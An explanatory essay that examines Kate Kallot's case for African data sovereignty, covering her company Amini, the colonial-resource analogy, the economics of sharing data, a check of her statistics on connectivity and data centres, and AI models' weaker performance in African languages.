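# Kate Kallot's arguments for African data sovereignty in the age of AI

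## Kate Kallot, Amini and the meaning of data sovereignty

Kate Kallot is the founder and chief executive of Amini, a company in Nairobi, Kenya, that builds data and computing infrastructure for governments and businesses. Since early 2025 she has argued in articles, speeches and interviews that African countries should collect, own and govern data about themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data, and she says Africa supplies data and labour to the industry while the profits and decisions stay in richer countries. She likens this to the colonial trade in natural resources. She makes the same case for the Caribbean, Latin America and much of Asia, which together with Africa she calls the Global South. She is asking for what is usually called data sovereignty, the power of a country or community to decide who collects data about it, what they do with it and what they pay.

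### Career and company

Kallot worked in the chip industry before turning to data sovereignty. At Intel she led development of the Neural Compute Stick, a USB device that let programmers add image recognition to small connected machines, according to MWC Barcelona's *Kate Kallot*, a speaker biography for a 2026 telecoms conference. At the chip designer Arm she worked on TinyML, machine learning that runs on small, low-power chips. At NVIDIA, whose processors train many of the largest AI models, she managed relations with outside developers and led the company's expansion into emerging markets. Ma (2025), in *AI and tech are potentially the biggest equalizers Africa has ever seen*, writes that she was NVIDIA's head of emerging areas and left in 2022.

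*Spotlight on Amini* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that she moved from New York to Nairobi that same year. In a 2024 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, she traced the company's origins to COP27, the UN climate conference of November 2022, where she spoke about AI and natural resources and decided that talking was not enough. The magazine Impakter dates the founding to 2023 instead and lists a second headquarters in Delaware.

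Amini's first product was information about land. The company applied machine learning to satellite images, weather records and ground measurements to estimate such things as the coming harvest on a single small farm. Kallot explained in a 2023 interview, Amini's *The Africa-Centric Approach at the Heart of Kate Kallot’s Bold Vision*, that agricultural insurers were the first buyers, followed by food and drink companies that wanted to trace their supply chains. Corporate clients paid for the information, while farmers received free advice by text message.

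Amini's product line looks quite different in 2026. The company now offers governments and enterprises in the Global South a stack of seven layers, from modular data centres and a private wireless network at the bottom to chat tools for civil servants and citizens at the top. In between are a cloud platform, software that turns paper archives into machine-readable records, and systems that link one ministry's data to another's. In June 2025 Amini had 25 employees, a memorandum of understanding in Ivory Coast, and projects in Barbados, India, Nepal and Cambodia, according to *Nairobi startup's bid to be 'operating system for global South'* (Barfield, 2025).

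Kallot's company, Amini, gains if governments accept her argument, because it sells the servers a ministry needs to keep its records locally. Her article *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*, which Gavi reprinted, calls for government initiatives that favour local over global computing power. It also recommends Amini's Earth Foundation Model as an example of what poorer countries should develop (a foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks).

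Such an interest means that statements about what Amini has achieved need support from outside Amini, but it does not make a claim false. The other side has interests too. Soulé (2024), in *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, observes that unrestricted cross-border data flows benefit American technology companies. The conference stage is a poor place to look for outside support for Amini's achievements. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI for Good [Appearance?]* examined the 2025 Geneva summit where Kallot gave a keynote. Of the 82 speakers on the summit's centre stage, 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society.

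### From missing data to ownership

Kallot's main public statements, in date order, are these:

- 2023: a profile in TIME, where she attributes Africa's slower development partly to a lack of data.
- February 2025: Kallot (2025), the article for the opinion service Project Syndicate, in print by 13 February, which warns that AI could become a new tool of colonisation.
- 9 July 2025: the Geneva keynote, with a transcript in Digital Watch's *AI in Africa* (2025), which asks whose freedom AI serves and describes Amini as an answer.
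- 31 May 2026: BBC World Service's *Kate Kallot, AI founder* (2026), an interview in which she objects that AI developers take the region's data "for free"; the radio broadcast followed on 1 June.
- September 2026: talks in New York at the Clinton Global Initiative, the MIT Solve Challenge Finals and the United Nations' SDG Media Zone, where she called Africa a source of raw data and "never the refinery".

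The keynote was part of the AI for Good Global Summit, which the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, ran in Geneva from 8 to 11 July 2025. eTrade for all's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* lists Kallot among the speakers.

Kallot's complaint changed between the first of these statements and the second. In 2023 it was that Africa had no single trusted source of environmental data, which she wanted Amini to become. Satellite companies, she argued in the 2023 interview, had built their products around large American farms that grow one crop. African smallholdings are tiny, mix several crops and often have no visible boundary, so the same images show much less. An insurer that cannot tell what happened on a plot cannot easily price a policy for it, and by Kallot's figures only a fifth of African smallholders had access to insurance. She made a similar argument about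 investors on a panel that TIME held in Kigali in late 2023, saying that data creates transparency, transparency creates trust, and trust brings investment. On this account Africa needs more and better data, and it hardly matters who owns the servers. Kallot told the panel with some pride that Amini had customers outside Africa.

On the same panel, Kallot said Amini had first looked for African investors because whenever an African start-up succeeded on foreign capital, the wealth went abroad. Most African investors did not understand the technology, so the company raised its money overseas after all. Her concern then was who owned companies, and in 2025 she applied much the same reasoning to data.

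Kallot widened her geographical focus before she changed her subject from data scarcity to data sovereignty. In the 2023 interview she wanted to "focus on Africa first" and treated other regions as a possibility for later. By October 2024, in Climate Solutions News' *Spotlight on Amini.ai* (2024), she was speaking of African countries and the Global South together, but the problem was still a shortage of reliable environmental data. Four months later, the Project Syndicate article introduced a new vocabulary of colonisation, dependency, control of the industry and its profits, and "principles of data sovereignty". On the public record, then, her subject changed between October 2024 and February 2025.

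Data scarcity remained a theme. In June 2025 Kallot told Barfield that emerging economies were still "very data-scarce" and warned against leaving data to be processed abroad. In April 2026 the BBC introduced her in Business Daily's *The founder tackling Africa’s data scarcity problem* (2026). Five weeks later the same presenter interviewed her for the World Service, in a programme that led with extraction, the taking of data or labour from a place while most of the profit and control go elsewhere.

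Kallot's complaints that Africa has hardly any data and that others are taking it are easier to reconcile if they concern different things, since a place with hardly any data has little to export. Soil measurements and paper archives are scarce in usable form. Text that Africans have put online and the labelling work that young Africans do for foreign AI companies already exist, and Kallot says others are taking these. The order of her advice to governments also connects the two complaints. She advises them to digitise their records first, then turn them into something that supports decisions, then keep the skills and servers in the country. On this reading, sovereignty is a condition to settle while the data is being created, before anyone can take it. Extraction is therefore a future risk for a ministry's paper files, and evidence that it is already happening has to come from elsewhere.

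Amini's products shifted from reports for insurers to infrastructure for states as Kallot's argument changed. The public statements do not show whether her convictions drove the change in the business or followed from it.

### Sovereignty, residency and localisation

In Geneva, Kallot mentioned "data sovereignty and residency" together, and public debate often conflates the two with a third term, localisation. To see how they differ, suppose the Kenyan health ministry keeps patient records in a Nairobi data centre that a foreign firm owns and operates.

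Data residency is the physical location where an organisation stores and processes data, which here is Kenya. Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country. If Kenya had such a rule for health records, the ministry would be obeying it. But keeping the records in Kenya does not determine whether Kenya has sovereignty over them. If the foreign firm holds the encryption keys, it can read the files. It may be able to raise its prices or shut the service down, and its home government may be able to order it to hand over the records. *True data sovereignty isn’t where it’s kept, but who has access* (Branscombe, 2026) likewise distinguishes residency, which depends on location, from sovereignty, which depends on access and ownership of the keys.

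Soulé, a researcher on Africa's foreign relations, argues that African policymakers often confuse sovereignty with localisation. She cites Senegal, which in 2021 moved government data from servers abroad into a national data centre. The head of the state digital agency declared that this resolved the question of digital sovereignty for good, but Huawei had built the centre and a Chinese loan had paid for it. She also cites reports that data from the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China also built, went to Shanghai every night. Data held by American companies is legally exposed too, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand it wherever it is stored.

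Where data is stored still matters. Drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes how that war has raised interest in arrangements that let a state store its data in another country under its own law. Such a state would give up data residency in the hope of keeping sovereignty. The article is sceptical and warns that the Global South may import old dependencies under a new name.

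Amini makes both kinds of promise in its sales material. Its assurance that "your servers and data never leave your borders" concerns residency. The company also makes a sound point about sovereignty when it warns customers that technology their own staff cannot operate or extend creates dependency. That warning also applies to Amini, because the company says it designs, builds and operates every layer of its stack, and it is a foreign firm to any customer outside Kenya. A government that replaces an American cloud with Amini's gains sovereignty only if it ends up with the keys, contract terms and trained staff to carry on without Amini. It would also want to know whether the Delaware office makes the company subject to American law.

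The phrase "country or community" is also ambiguous. According to the conference biography, Amini helps nations to "own and monetize their data", whereas in Geneva Kallot said that data should serve the people who generate it. A state can fully control its farmers' records and pass nothing on to them. Soulé adds that localisation raises questions about citizens' digital rights and about whether civil society can check abuses by local governments.

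### The argument in five steps

Kallot makes her case in speeches and short articles, and the order of her points varies. The reconstruction below draws mainly on the Project Syndicate article and the Geneva keynote, and lists the kind of evidence each step requires.

1. Africa and the rest of the Global South supply data and labour to the AI industry, while others keep most of the profit and control, as in colonial economies. This needs evidence about who gets paid for what, and a test of whether data behaves enough like a raw material for the comparison to hold.
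2. AI models learn largely from the internet, so they represent people who are offline, and their languages and knowledge, badly or not at all. Counts of the unconnected are a start, but the step also needs evidence of what the models learned from and how they perform for the people in question.
3. Africa has very little of the world's computing capacity, so its data goes abroad for processing and its developers depend on foreign suppliers. Data-centre statistics bear on this, provided that they measure what Kallot takes them to measure.
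4. If countries owned and ran their own data systems, more of the income, skills and useful technology would stay at home. This is a prediction about cause and effect, and only actual projects can test it.
5. Governments should therefore build and share local infrastructure, give preference to local computing and refuse foreign technology that does not serve them. A recommendation like this has to beat the alternatives on cost, including the alternative of renting foreign computing on better terms.

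Even if Kallot is right about labour, training data and data centres, local ownership might not pay. A country could spend more on its own data centre than a foreign cloud would have charged, then find that few local firms need it. Soulé reports that several African governments that require local storage also struggle to supply reliable electricity and fast connections, and that requiring local storage has not necessarily brought digital development or better data protection by itself.

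## The comparison between data and raw materials

Kallot likens Africa's place in the AI industry to that of a colony that exported minerals and crops and bought manufactured goods. In her MIT Solve talk of September 2026, which SDGCounting and Kickert quote, she said Africa had "always been the source, never the refinery" and called data the last resource that others want it to export raw. She told BBC World Service that the region loses out because its data is "being extracted for free" to train AI systems and its young people label data at the bottom of the industry, where the work creates the least value. In her February 2025 article, which Gavi reprinted, she wrote that the technology industry is extractive "like colonial economies".

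The comparison is partly personal. In Digital Watch's transcript of the Geneva keynote, Kallot recalls her grandfather, a police officer born under French rule in what is now the Central African Republic. He wondered why a country so rich in natural resources and talent did not develop like the places he visited, and he went home to change that. He became chief of the national police. In 1969, she says, the dictator Jean-Bédel Bokassa killed him, fearing officials who had refused to take part in his corruption. Her example of a resource-rich country that stayed poor therefore includes a domestic ruler as well as a colonial power.

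Neema Iyer, who founded the Ugandan civic technology organisation Pollicy, has studied the colonial pattern in more detail. *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams* (Iyer, Achieng and colleagues, 2021) explains that colonial trade policy favoured the bulk export of raw commodities and so held back local processing and manufacturing. The long-term result was a shortage of capital, skilled workers and links between local markets. On this account, a colony that exported unrefined ore lost the ore and also went on lacking the firms and skills that refining it would have built.

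The table pairs parts of that trade with parts of the AI industry. Kallot names the raw data, the labour, the refinery and the profits. The finished good and the judgements in the last column are inferences.

| Colonial trade | AI industry | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Ore | Text, images, records and measurements | Poorly, if the original stays at home when a copy leaves |
| Mine labour | Data labelling and content moderation | Well on pay and control, less well on coercion |
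| Refinery | Data centres and teams that train models | Partly, because labelling is also a stage of processing |
| Finished good sold back | AI subscriptions and cloud services | Partly, because some services are free to users |
| Lost revenue | Profits, taxes and skilled jobs abroad | Depends on what the data could have earned at home |

### Labelling as extraction

Data labelling means attaching descriptions to examples, such as drawing a box round each pedestrian in a street photograph, so that a model can learn from them. In Geneva, Kallot said that brilliant developers "from Kenya to the Philippines" were stuck in this work after studying computer science, with no chance to build things their own regions need. She gave no figure for how many. She was more cautious with the BBC, saying that "some" of the young people in labelling had studied the subject.

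Iyer and colleagues report that African digital workers earned as little as $9 a day working on technologies that can bring in billions. Many did not know what their work was for, and they hesitated to ask for higher pay because the platforms could turn to cheaper workers. Facebook paid its American content moderators at least $1,000 each for psychological harm but did not offer this compensation to moderators in other countries.

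Nine dollars a day is very little compared with billions in revenue, but these figures do not show how much of the revenue comes from labelling. They also predate today's chatbots. Iyer and colleagues add that digital workers earn more than their counterparts in traditional jobs, and that experts and workers worry stricter labour laws would drive the companies elsewhere. If Kenyan programmers label data because Kenya has too few programming jobs, they would be worse off without the labelling work unless they had better jobs to move into.

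Labelling also complicates the refinery comparison, because it is a stage of refining that Kenyans already do. It turns raw photographs into something a model can learn from. Most of the profit still goes abroad, because the companies that commission the labels own them. Moving more processing to Africa would not change that unless ownership moved there too.

### What a country loses when it hands over a copy

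A ministry that sends a dataset abroad can keep the original, whereas a mine that exports a tonne of copper no longer has it. Economists call data a non-rival good because one party can use it without leaving less for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts data with a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time. A data labeller's time is also rival, because an hour spent on one task cannot be spent on another. Non-rivalry is therefore an objection to what Kallot says about data, but not to her complaint about labour.

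The owner of a dataset can sell copies of it to several buyers, while a mining company can sell a tonne of copper only once. To take an example with invented figures, suppose a Kenyan county spends $100,000 on mapping the boundaries of its small farms on foot, because satellite images show them poorly. A foreign AI company would pay $60,000 for the file, a local insurer $40,000 and a local fertiliser seller $30,000. If the county sells a copy to each, it earns $130,000 and still has the map.

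Now suppose that the county gives the foreign company a free copy of the map with no conditions, and the company resells it to anyone for $5,000. The county still has its map, but it is no longer the only seller. The insurer and the fertiliser seller will not pay the county more than $5,000 each, so its income falls from $130,000 to $10,000 at most. It also can no longer demand training for its surveyors, or free use of the company's harvest forecasts, in exchange for the map. The county will regain some bargaining power as families divide their plots, because the company will eventually need a new map.

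In allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), Kenya's outgoing data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, warns of a similar weakness at the national level. She says dependence on foreign platforms and limited technical capacity undermine Kenya in negotiations with global technology firms. This supports a local refinery for a reason the copper comparison leaves out. A county that can produce its own harvest forecasts can turn down a bad offer, even if the forecasts earn it very little.

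Copying data abroad leaves the original at home only if someone there had it to begin with. Facebook's Free Basics app, which gave people free access to a selection of online services, was running in 28 African countries by July 2019. According to Iyer and colleagues, Facebook stored all the data from the app on its own servers. They complain more generally that companies conceal the data they collect in Africa, so governments cannot use it for the public good. The comparison with ore is much closer in such cases, because the company that holds the data does not have to share it, even though others could use it without diminishing it.

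### What non-rivalry implies for restricting access

If many parties can use the same data at once, locking it up wastes some of its value. Jones and Tonetti built a mathematical model to estimate how much. Each firm in the model produces goods with workers and data, and each sale generates more data. The simplest version gives a firm's output as

output = D^η × L

where D is the firm's data, L is its workforce and η measures how much data matters. With their main value for η, 0.06, doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4 per cent. That is a modest effect for one firm, but every firm can learn from the data of all the others, so the gain from sharing grows with the size of the economy.

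They then compare rules of ownership. When consumers own the data about themselves, they sell 49 per cent of it to other firms, and welfare, which counts consumption and privacy, reaches 99.5 per cent of the best possible level. When firms own the data, they sell only 13 per cent because they fear that rivals will use it to displace them, and welfare is 92.5 per cent of the best possible level. If the government bans sales, welfare drops to about 40 per cent.

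The last figure is a weaker argument against data localisation than it looks, because it assumes a much harsher rule than most governments would consider. Under that rule, no firm may sell data to any other, whereas a Kenyan ban on exports would still let Kenyan firms trade data among themselves. A law that only required local storage might not restrict foreign use at all. Jones and Tonetti present their numbers as an illustration of the forces at work, not as estimates for a real economy.

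From Kallot's point of view, a bigger gap is that the model contains only one economy, so the gains from sharing go to that economy's own consumers. It cannot show whether Kenya is better off when a Californian company uses Kenyan data and keeps the profit. It also doesn't estimate the price of African data. Jones and Tonetti make what they call a casual guess that data accounts for no more than 5 per cent of GDP, which suggests that the lost revenue could be smaller than a comparison with diamonds or copper implies.

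Even so, the model gives a good reason to sell access to data instead of forbidding it. An owner who charges several users can collect a share from each, while a ban brings in nothing. This is compatible with Kallot's position, since she objected on the BBC to extraction "for free", and in her 2025 article she envisaged some countries producing data, others transforming it and others buying it. However, the model supports ownership by the people whom the data describes, and a ministry that held farmers' records could hoard them much as a firm would.

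Some African policymakers want a stricter rule. allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026) describes a roundtable held that April at a United Nations conference of African ministers in Tangier. At the roundtable, "sovereign data" meant data that Africans store, process and govern within the continent. Under such a rule, the county with the farm map would lose its largest customer, the foreign company, unless that company moved its processing to Africa. The two local buyers would pay $70,000 between them, which is less than the cost of the survey, so the county might never make the map.

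Restricting data flows at the continent's borders would at least do less damage than restricting them at each country's. Jones and Tonetti suggest that data is easier than ideas to keep within a border, which could give a populous country such as China an advantage. By the same reasoning, firms in a small African country that closed its borders to data would have little data to learn from.

### Data colonialism and digital extractivism

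Scholars were comparing data with colonial resources well before Kallot, and some of them draw more radical conclusions. Couldry and Mejias (2021) argue in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* that companies that turn human life into data for profit are appropriating a new kind of resource. They mean the term "data colonialism" literally and compare this appropriation to the seizure of land that began historical colonialism. They argue that it can happen anywhere, including in rich countries, and that its centres are in both the West and China.

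Segura and Waisbord, whose criticism Couldry and Mejias discuss, argue that the spread of data collection is not colonial because it lacks the brutal physical violence of conquest. They prefer to call it data extractivism. Couldry and Mejias acknowledge the difference in violence but reply that colonial methods always varied, and that colonialism was defined by a claim by a few to the resources of the whole world. Their reply depends on this definition, which people who think first of forced labour and massacres may not accept.

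The same article also covers a different concern from the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who argues that people who speak loosely of colonialism can treat formerly colonised countries as victims with no power to act. Kallot largely avoids this, since in her Geneva talk she celebrated things Africans had built, such as a windmill that a boy in Malawi made to power his family's home.

Kallot's complaint is narrower than that of Couldry and Mejias. She wants African firms and states to refine data and sell the results. Couldry and Mejias question whether anyone should turn daily life into data for profit, and their theory covers both Facebook and a Nairobi company that does the same. They also warn that technological sovereignty can be as much of a threat as data colonialism when governments practise it as nationalism, citing Russia and Iran. Their criticism applies more to a farm map with the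 owners' names on it than to rainfall measurements, which reveal little about anyone's life.

Iyer's position is closer to Kallot's. In *Neema Iyer* (2022), a Stanford HAI interview, she compares the growing importance of data with that of South African diamonds in the 1860s and calls for digital sovereignty. But her list of nine forms of digital extractivism is much broader than Kallot's two levels. It includes lending apps with extreme interest rates, tests of biometric tools on refugees, and the mining of a physical raw material, the Congolese ore coltan, which is used in phones.

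Two more items on Iyer's list complicate the case for refining data locally. Iyer and colleagues count foreign venture capital as a form of extraction, partly because investors take their profits home. According to SDGCounting and Kickert, Amini has disclosed about $6 million in funding from investors that include the American firm Salesforce Ventures. A company that processes data in Nairobi can keep wages and skills in Kenya while part of its profit goes to California. Iyer and colleagues also observe that local companies copy extractive practices, either because they are unaware of the harm or because they want to stay competitive.

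The other awkward item is tax avoidance. Iyer and colleagues propose taxing multinationals on the business they do in each country, which could recover some of the lost revenue without any new data centres. Couldry and Mejias also want taxes on large technology companies, whereas Kallot's 2025 article mentions tax policy only as a way to support local initiatives.

### Karen Hao's objection to "data rich"

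The resource comparison may also encourage the trade that Kallot condemns. In the interview *Data Rich* (Hao, 2026), the journalist Karen Hao argues that calling poorer countries "data rich" helps wealthy ones justify taking what they want. She says that governments with little capital offer their data, minerals and workers in return for a seat at the table, and end up giving richer countries still more power over them. She quotes Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media in New Zealand. They say that outsiders took their land and tried to sell it back, and are now doing the same with their data "as a service".

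Kallot is vulnerable to this objection. She used the phrase "data-rich" at the end of her 2025 article and again in Geneva, and calling Africa "the source" suggests that it has something worth taking.

A reply to Hao can be inferred from Kallot's statements, though Kallot has not given it herself. In both places, she uses "data-rich" to describe an ecosystem she hopes to see, not African countries as they are. She told UBS in 2024 that a lack of data was holding back work on sustainability, which is not an invitation to extract data. She also tells governments to reject AI that does not serve them, so she is not asking them to give up their data in exchange for a say in AI. Both women also favour small models that suit local needs.

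The reply deals with the phrase better than with the worry about selling. Hao's example of a good project is the Māori speech recognition tool that the broadcaster Te Hiku developed in constant consultation with its community. Te Hiku decided from the start never to give the data to large technology companies. A county with the same rule would refuse to sell its farm map to the foreign buyer at any price. Kallot's idea of sovereignty allows that choice, but a government that has paid for its own data centres will be under pressure to earn the money back by selling data.

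## The figures on missing data and the training of AI models

Kallot's case relies on four figures. She says that 2.6 billion people are offline, that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, that Africa has about 1 per cent of that capacity but 19 per cent of the world's people, and that Africa processes only 2 per cent of its own data. The figures for offline people and African data centres are well supported, apart from one error. The 90 per cent figure applies to a narrower category than the one Kallot described, and the 2 per cent figure has no known published source.

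### People offline

The figure of 2.6 billion people offline is an estimate for 2024 by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the agency that ran the Geneva summit. ITU (2026) now puts the number at 2 billion, or 24 per cent of the world's population, and has revised its 2025 estimate down to 2.1 billion.

In her February 2025 article, Kallot correctly called 2.6 billion people a third of humanity. Five months later in Geneva, she described the same number as "half of the world's population", which would have been about four billion. Her figure for Africa is sounder. According to Ma, she said in October 2025 that nearly a billion Africans were offline. The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*, which uses ITU data for that year, implies that 64 per cent of Africans, or about a billion people, were offline.

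Most people who are offline could get a signal, since 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Xalam Analytics' *The State of African Digital Infrastructure* (2025) estimates that nearly half the people in sub-Saharan Africa have 4G coverage but do not use fast broadband, because of its cost, a lack of suitable phones and other factors. Data centres would do little to lower that cost or provide suitable phones.

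### Where the data centres are and who runs them

Kallot told the Geneva audience that 90 per cent of data-centre capacity "sits in two countries". She gave no source, but the figure probably comes from a 2025 New York Times article that quotes her, which the NZ Herald reprinted. According to the article, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the figure for data centres operated by these companies.

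Much of the evidence came from the Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu. They used the customer websites of nine large cloud companies to record the places where each offered AI computing at the end of 2024. American firms ran 87 of these hubs, Chinese firms 39 and European firms six. Of these, 63 of the American hubs and 19 of the Chinese ones were outside the operator's home country. A hub may consist of one data centre or several, so these counts do not measure capacity.

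Two other sources do measure capacity or performance by location. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives an industry body's 2026 estimate of 67.7 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide, with 29.2 in the United States and 8.5 in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only the large clusters of chips that companies and governments use for AI. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the clusters' combined performance and China about 15 per cent.

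| Measure | US and China together |
|---|---|
| Cloud AI hubs, by operator's nationality, end of 2024 | 95% |
| The same hubs, counting only those in the operator's home country | 33% |
| Capacity of all data centres, by location, 2026 | 56% |
| Performance of AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 | 90% |

Kallot's sentence would therefore have been accurate if she had said "AI supercomputers". But the operators' nationality is more relevant to an argument about sovereignty, because an American company's data centre in Johannesburg is still subject to American law.

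### Africa's share

Barfield traces the figure of 1 per cent to a 2024 report by Xalam Analytics, an American research firm. Xalam was already publishing a similar estimate in 2021. According to the *Data centres in Africa report*, that estimate referred to co-location, space that data-centre owners rent to other companies. Xalam's 2025 brief, which counts about 500 megawatts of commercial capacity in Africa, also leaves out the facilities that banks and telecoms companies run for themselves.

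Newer estimates are similar. Okonji (2026) reports in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* that Guy Zibi, Xalam's managing partner, puts African capacity at 500 to 600 megawatts. That is 0.7 to 0.9 per cent of the 67.7 gigawatts worldwide, although the African and global estimates may not cover the same kinds of facility. Aimuengheuwa (2026) cites a slightly lower share in *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity*, along with a forecast that African capacity will triple by 2030, which would only keep pace with the rest of the world. Zibi puts Africa's share of AI computing lower still, at roughly 0.2 per cent.

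Commercial capacity is also very uneven within Africa. South Africa has 70 per cent of it, by Xalam's estimate. The other African countries, home to more than a sixth of the world's people, share about 150 megawatts, or 0.2 per cent of the world total.

Comparing Africa's share of computing with its share of the world's population favours Kallot's argument, because companies build data centres where they expect paying customers, and Africa produces only about 3 per cent of the world's economic output. But Africa's share of computing is low even compared with its share of output. Zibi thinks governments can change this by bringing their own computing home, since "infrastructure follows". His view supports Kallot's advice that governments favour local computing, provided they have the electricity. Onyeagoro (2026), in *Where Is Africa's Data Actually Being Stored?*, calculates that one 50-megawatt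 site would take nearly 1 per cent of Nigeria's peak generating capacity.

The claim that Africa processes only 2 per cent of its data is much weaker. Kallot made it to Barfield in June 2025, and rundownstudio used it in *Embedded Podcast* to advertise an interview with her, but neither names a study to support it. The nearest published estimate, which Onyeagoro credits to the World Bank's private-sector arm, the IFC, and the mobile industry association GSMA, is that more than 80 per cent of African data is hosted abroad, which is a measure of storage rather than processing. If Africa stored 20 per cent of its data and processed 2 per cent, nine-tenths of what it stored would have to go abroad for processing. That seems unlikely for bank accounts and tax records, which computers usually process where they are stored. The claim also needs a definition of "data", since a total in gigabytes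 would be largely video.

### How people go missing from a model

Kallot argues that being unconnected means being invisible to AI. The main steps by which this can happen are as follows:

1. Developers collect web pages, books and other text. Someone who has never been online has left no posts, reviews or articles for them to copy.
2. Software sorts the text by language and discards what looks like rubbish. It makes more mistakes with languages it has rarely met, so some of the little text in those languages gets lost.
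3. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into frequently occurring fragments. Because most of the text is in a few languages, a sentence in Yoruba usually breaks into more fragments than its English translation, which makes it slower and more expensive to process.
4. The model learns by predicting the next fragment, over and over. Patterns that occur billions of times shape it strongly, and rare ones hardly at all.
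5. People rate the model's answers so that developers can improve it. If few of the raters speak Hausa, errors in Hausa survive.

Lack of internet access explains only part of the gap. Africans made up about 9 per cent of the world's internet users in 2025, according to the ITU, but many of them write in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese, so a model may learn from a Kenyan's posts without learning any Kikuyu. Offline people still appear in what journalists, officials and researchers write, though they have no say in it. The 2.6 billion figure is a poor count of the people whom models represent badly, because it leaves out many who are online.

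Tests confirm that AI models have done worse in African languages. For IrokoBench, a set of tests published in 2025, David Adelani and colleagues had people translate existing questions into 17 African languages. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, solve school arithmetic problems and answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The 16 models tested did much worse in these languages than in English or French. The best open model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reached 63 per cent of the performance of the best commercial one, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some models improved when the questions were first translated back into English, so part of their difficulty was with the language rather than the task.

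AfroBench, another 2025 benchmark, covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task. Jessica Ojo and colleagues found large gaps between English and African languages on most tasks, and the results varied with how much text was available in each language, as expected from the steps above. Both benchmarks tested models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of the gap's current size. IrokoBench also provides little evidence about Kallot's concern for African knowledge and culture, since its questions came from English-language tests.

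Kallot goes further and says that the exclusion is "by design". If she means that developers set out to exclude Africans, these results do not support her. A company that simply collected the cheapest text and served its richest customers would produce the same pattern. According to the New York Times article, OpenAI has a programme to adapt its products to local languages. The evidence fits a weaker reading, that developers made choices with foreseeable effects on Africans. US chip policy came closer to deliberate exclusion. The Biden administration left Kenya off its list of countries with open access to advanced chips, though the Trump administration scrapped that policy in May 2025.

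### Small fields and large pixels

Data can also be missing because satellite images lack detail. Digitalic's *La ribellione dell'AI Africana e i satelliti che non ti vedono* (2026), an Italian profile of Kallot, describes an African field as one confused pixel in images from the American satellite programme Landsat. Calculation puts such a field at only slightly more than one pixel.

A square field of half a hectare measures about 71 metres on each side, and a Landsat pixel is 30 metres across. If the field lines up with the pixel grid, it contains between one and four whole pixels. The other pixels that touch the field mix its colour with that of a neighbour's crop, a path or some trees. If the field lies at an angle to the grid, it may not contain any whole pixels.

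The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-metre pixels. Six or seven fit along each side of the same field, so it contains between 36 and 49 whole pixels. That is enough to average out some of the noise and to notice that one end of the field is doing badly, but not to separate maize from the beans growing between its rows. LCLUC, a NASA research programme on land use, notes that farms of under two hectares produce about a third of the world's food but are hard to map with coarse- or moderate-resolution images.

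Even a sharp satellite image shows only how a field looks from above. To estimate the harvest from it, someone has to visit a sample of fields, record what is growing there and weigh the crop. A model can then learn which colours, at which time of year, correspond to which yields. Agrilinks' *What's the Ground Truth?* argues that the lack of such measurements is the fundamental constraint, now that private satellites offer one-metre images.

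*Satellite-based assessment of yield variation and its determinants in smallholder African systems* found, more encouragingly, that high-resolution images could predict yields about as accurately as traditional surveys, even with little or no training data from the field. But those surveys also contain errors, so an estimate that is good enough to show whether fertiliser works across a district may still be too rough for deciding whether one farmer should receive an insurance payment.

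Kallot complains in the Digitalic profile that the Global North owns and controls climate data. Anyone can download Landsat and Sentinel-2 images for free, so ownership is hardly the obstacle for those. African countries lack ground measurements, but they can collect those themselves and set terms for their use from the start.

### Data that is both missing and taken

Kallot complains that African data is missing from large models and that developers take it for free. Both complaints can be checked for each kind of data.

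| Kind of data | Missing from large models? | Taken without payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Online text by Africans in English or French | Partly | Often |
| Online text in African languages | Mostly, because there is so little | Often |
| Records that exist only on paper | Yes | Not yet |
| Measurements of soil and harvests | Mostly | Sometimes, when foreign projects keep them |
| Labels that African workers attach to data | No | No, but for low pay |

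The complaints that data is too scarce and that it is taken without payment can both be true of text in African languages. A developer may copy every Hausa page on the web without paying anyone and still have too little text for the model to write good Hausa. The remedies then conflict, because improving the model requires more Hausa text, while the writers' best source of bargaining power is to supply less.

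Suppose a Nigerian broadcaster owns 5,000 hours of transcribed Hausa radio. If it refuses to share them, foreign models will probably keep making mistakes with spoken Hausa, and Hausa speakers will have to use English or put up with the errors. A local company with exclusive access might build something better, but only if it can find the money and computing power. In the meantime, the refusal mostly harms listeners rather than the broadcaster.

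The broadcaster could instead license the recordings. It might ask for a fee, free use of the resulting speech tool in Nigerian schools, and published error rates for Hausa. A time limit would be harder to enforce, because a developer cannot easily remove one set of recordings from a model already trained on them. The fee may also be small, because developers pay for data that brings in customers and most Hausa speakers have little to spend on AI. The free tool could therefore be worth more to Nigeria than the cash.

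Licensing suits scarce data that one organisation controls. It would do little for the author of a single web page, who has almost no bargaining power. It is also a poor fit for medical records, because leaks could harm patients.

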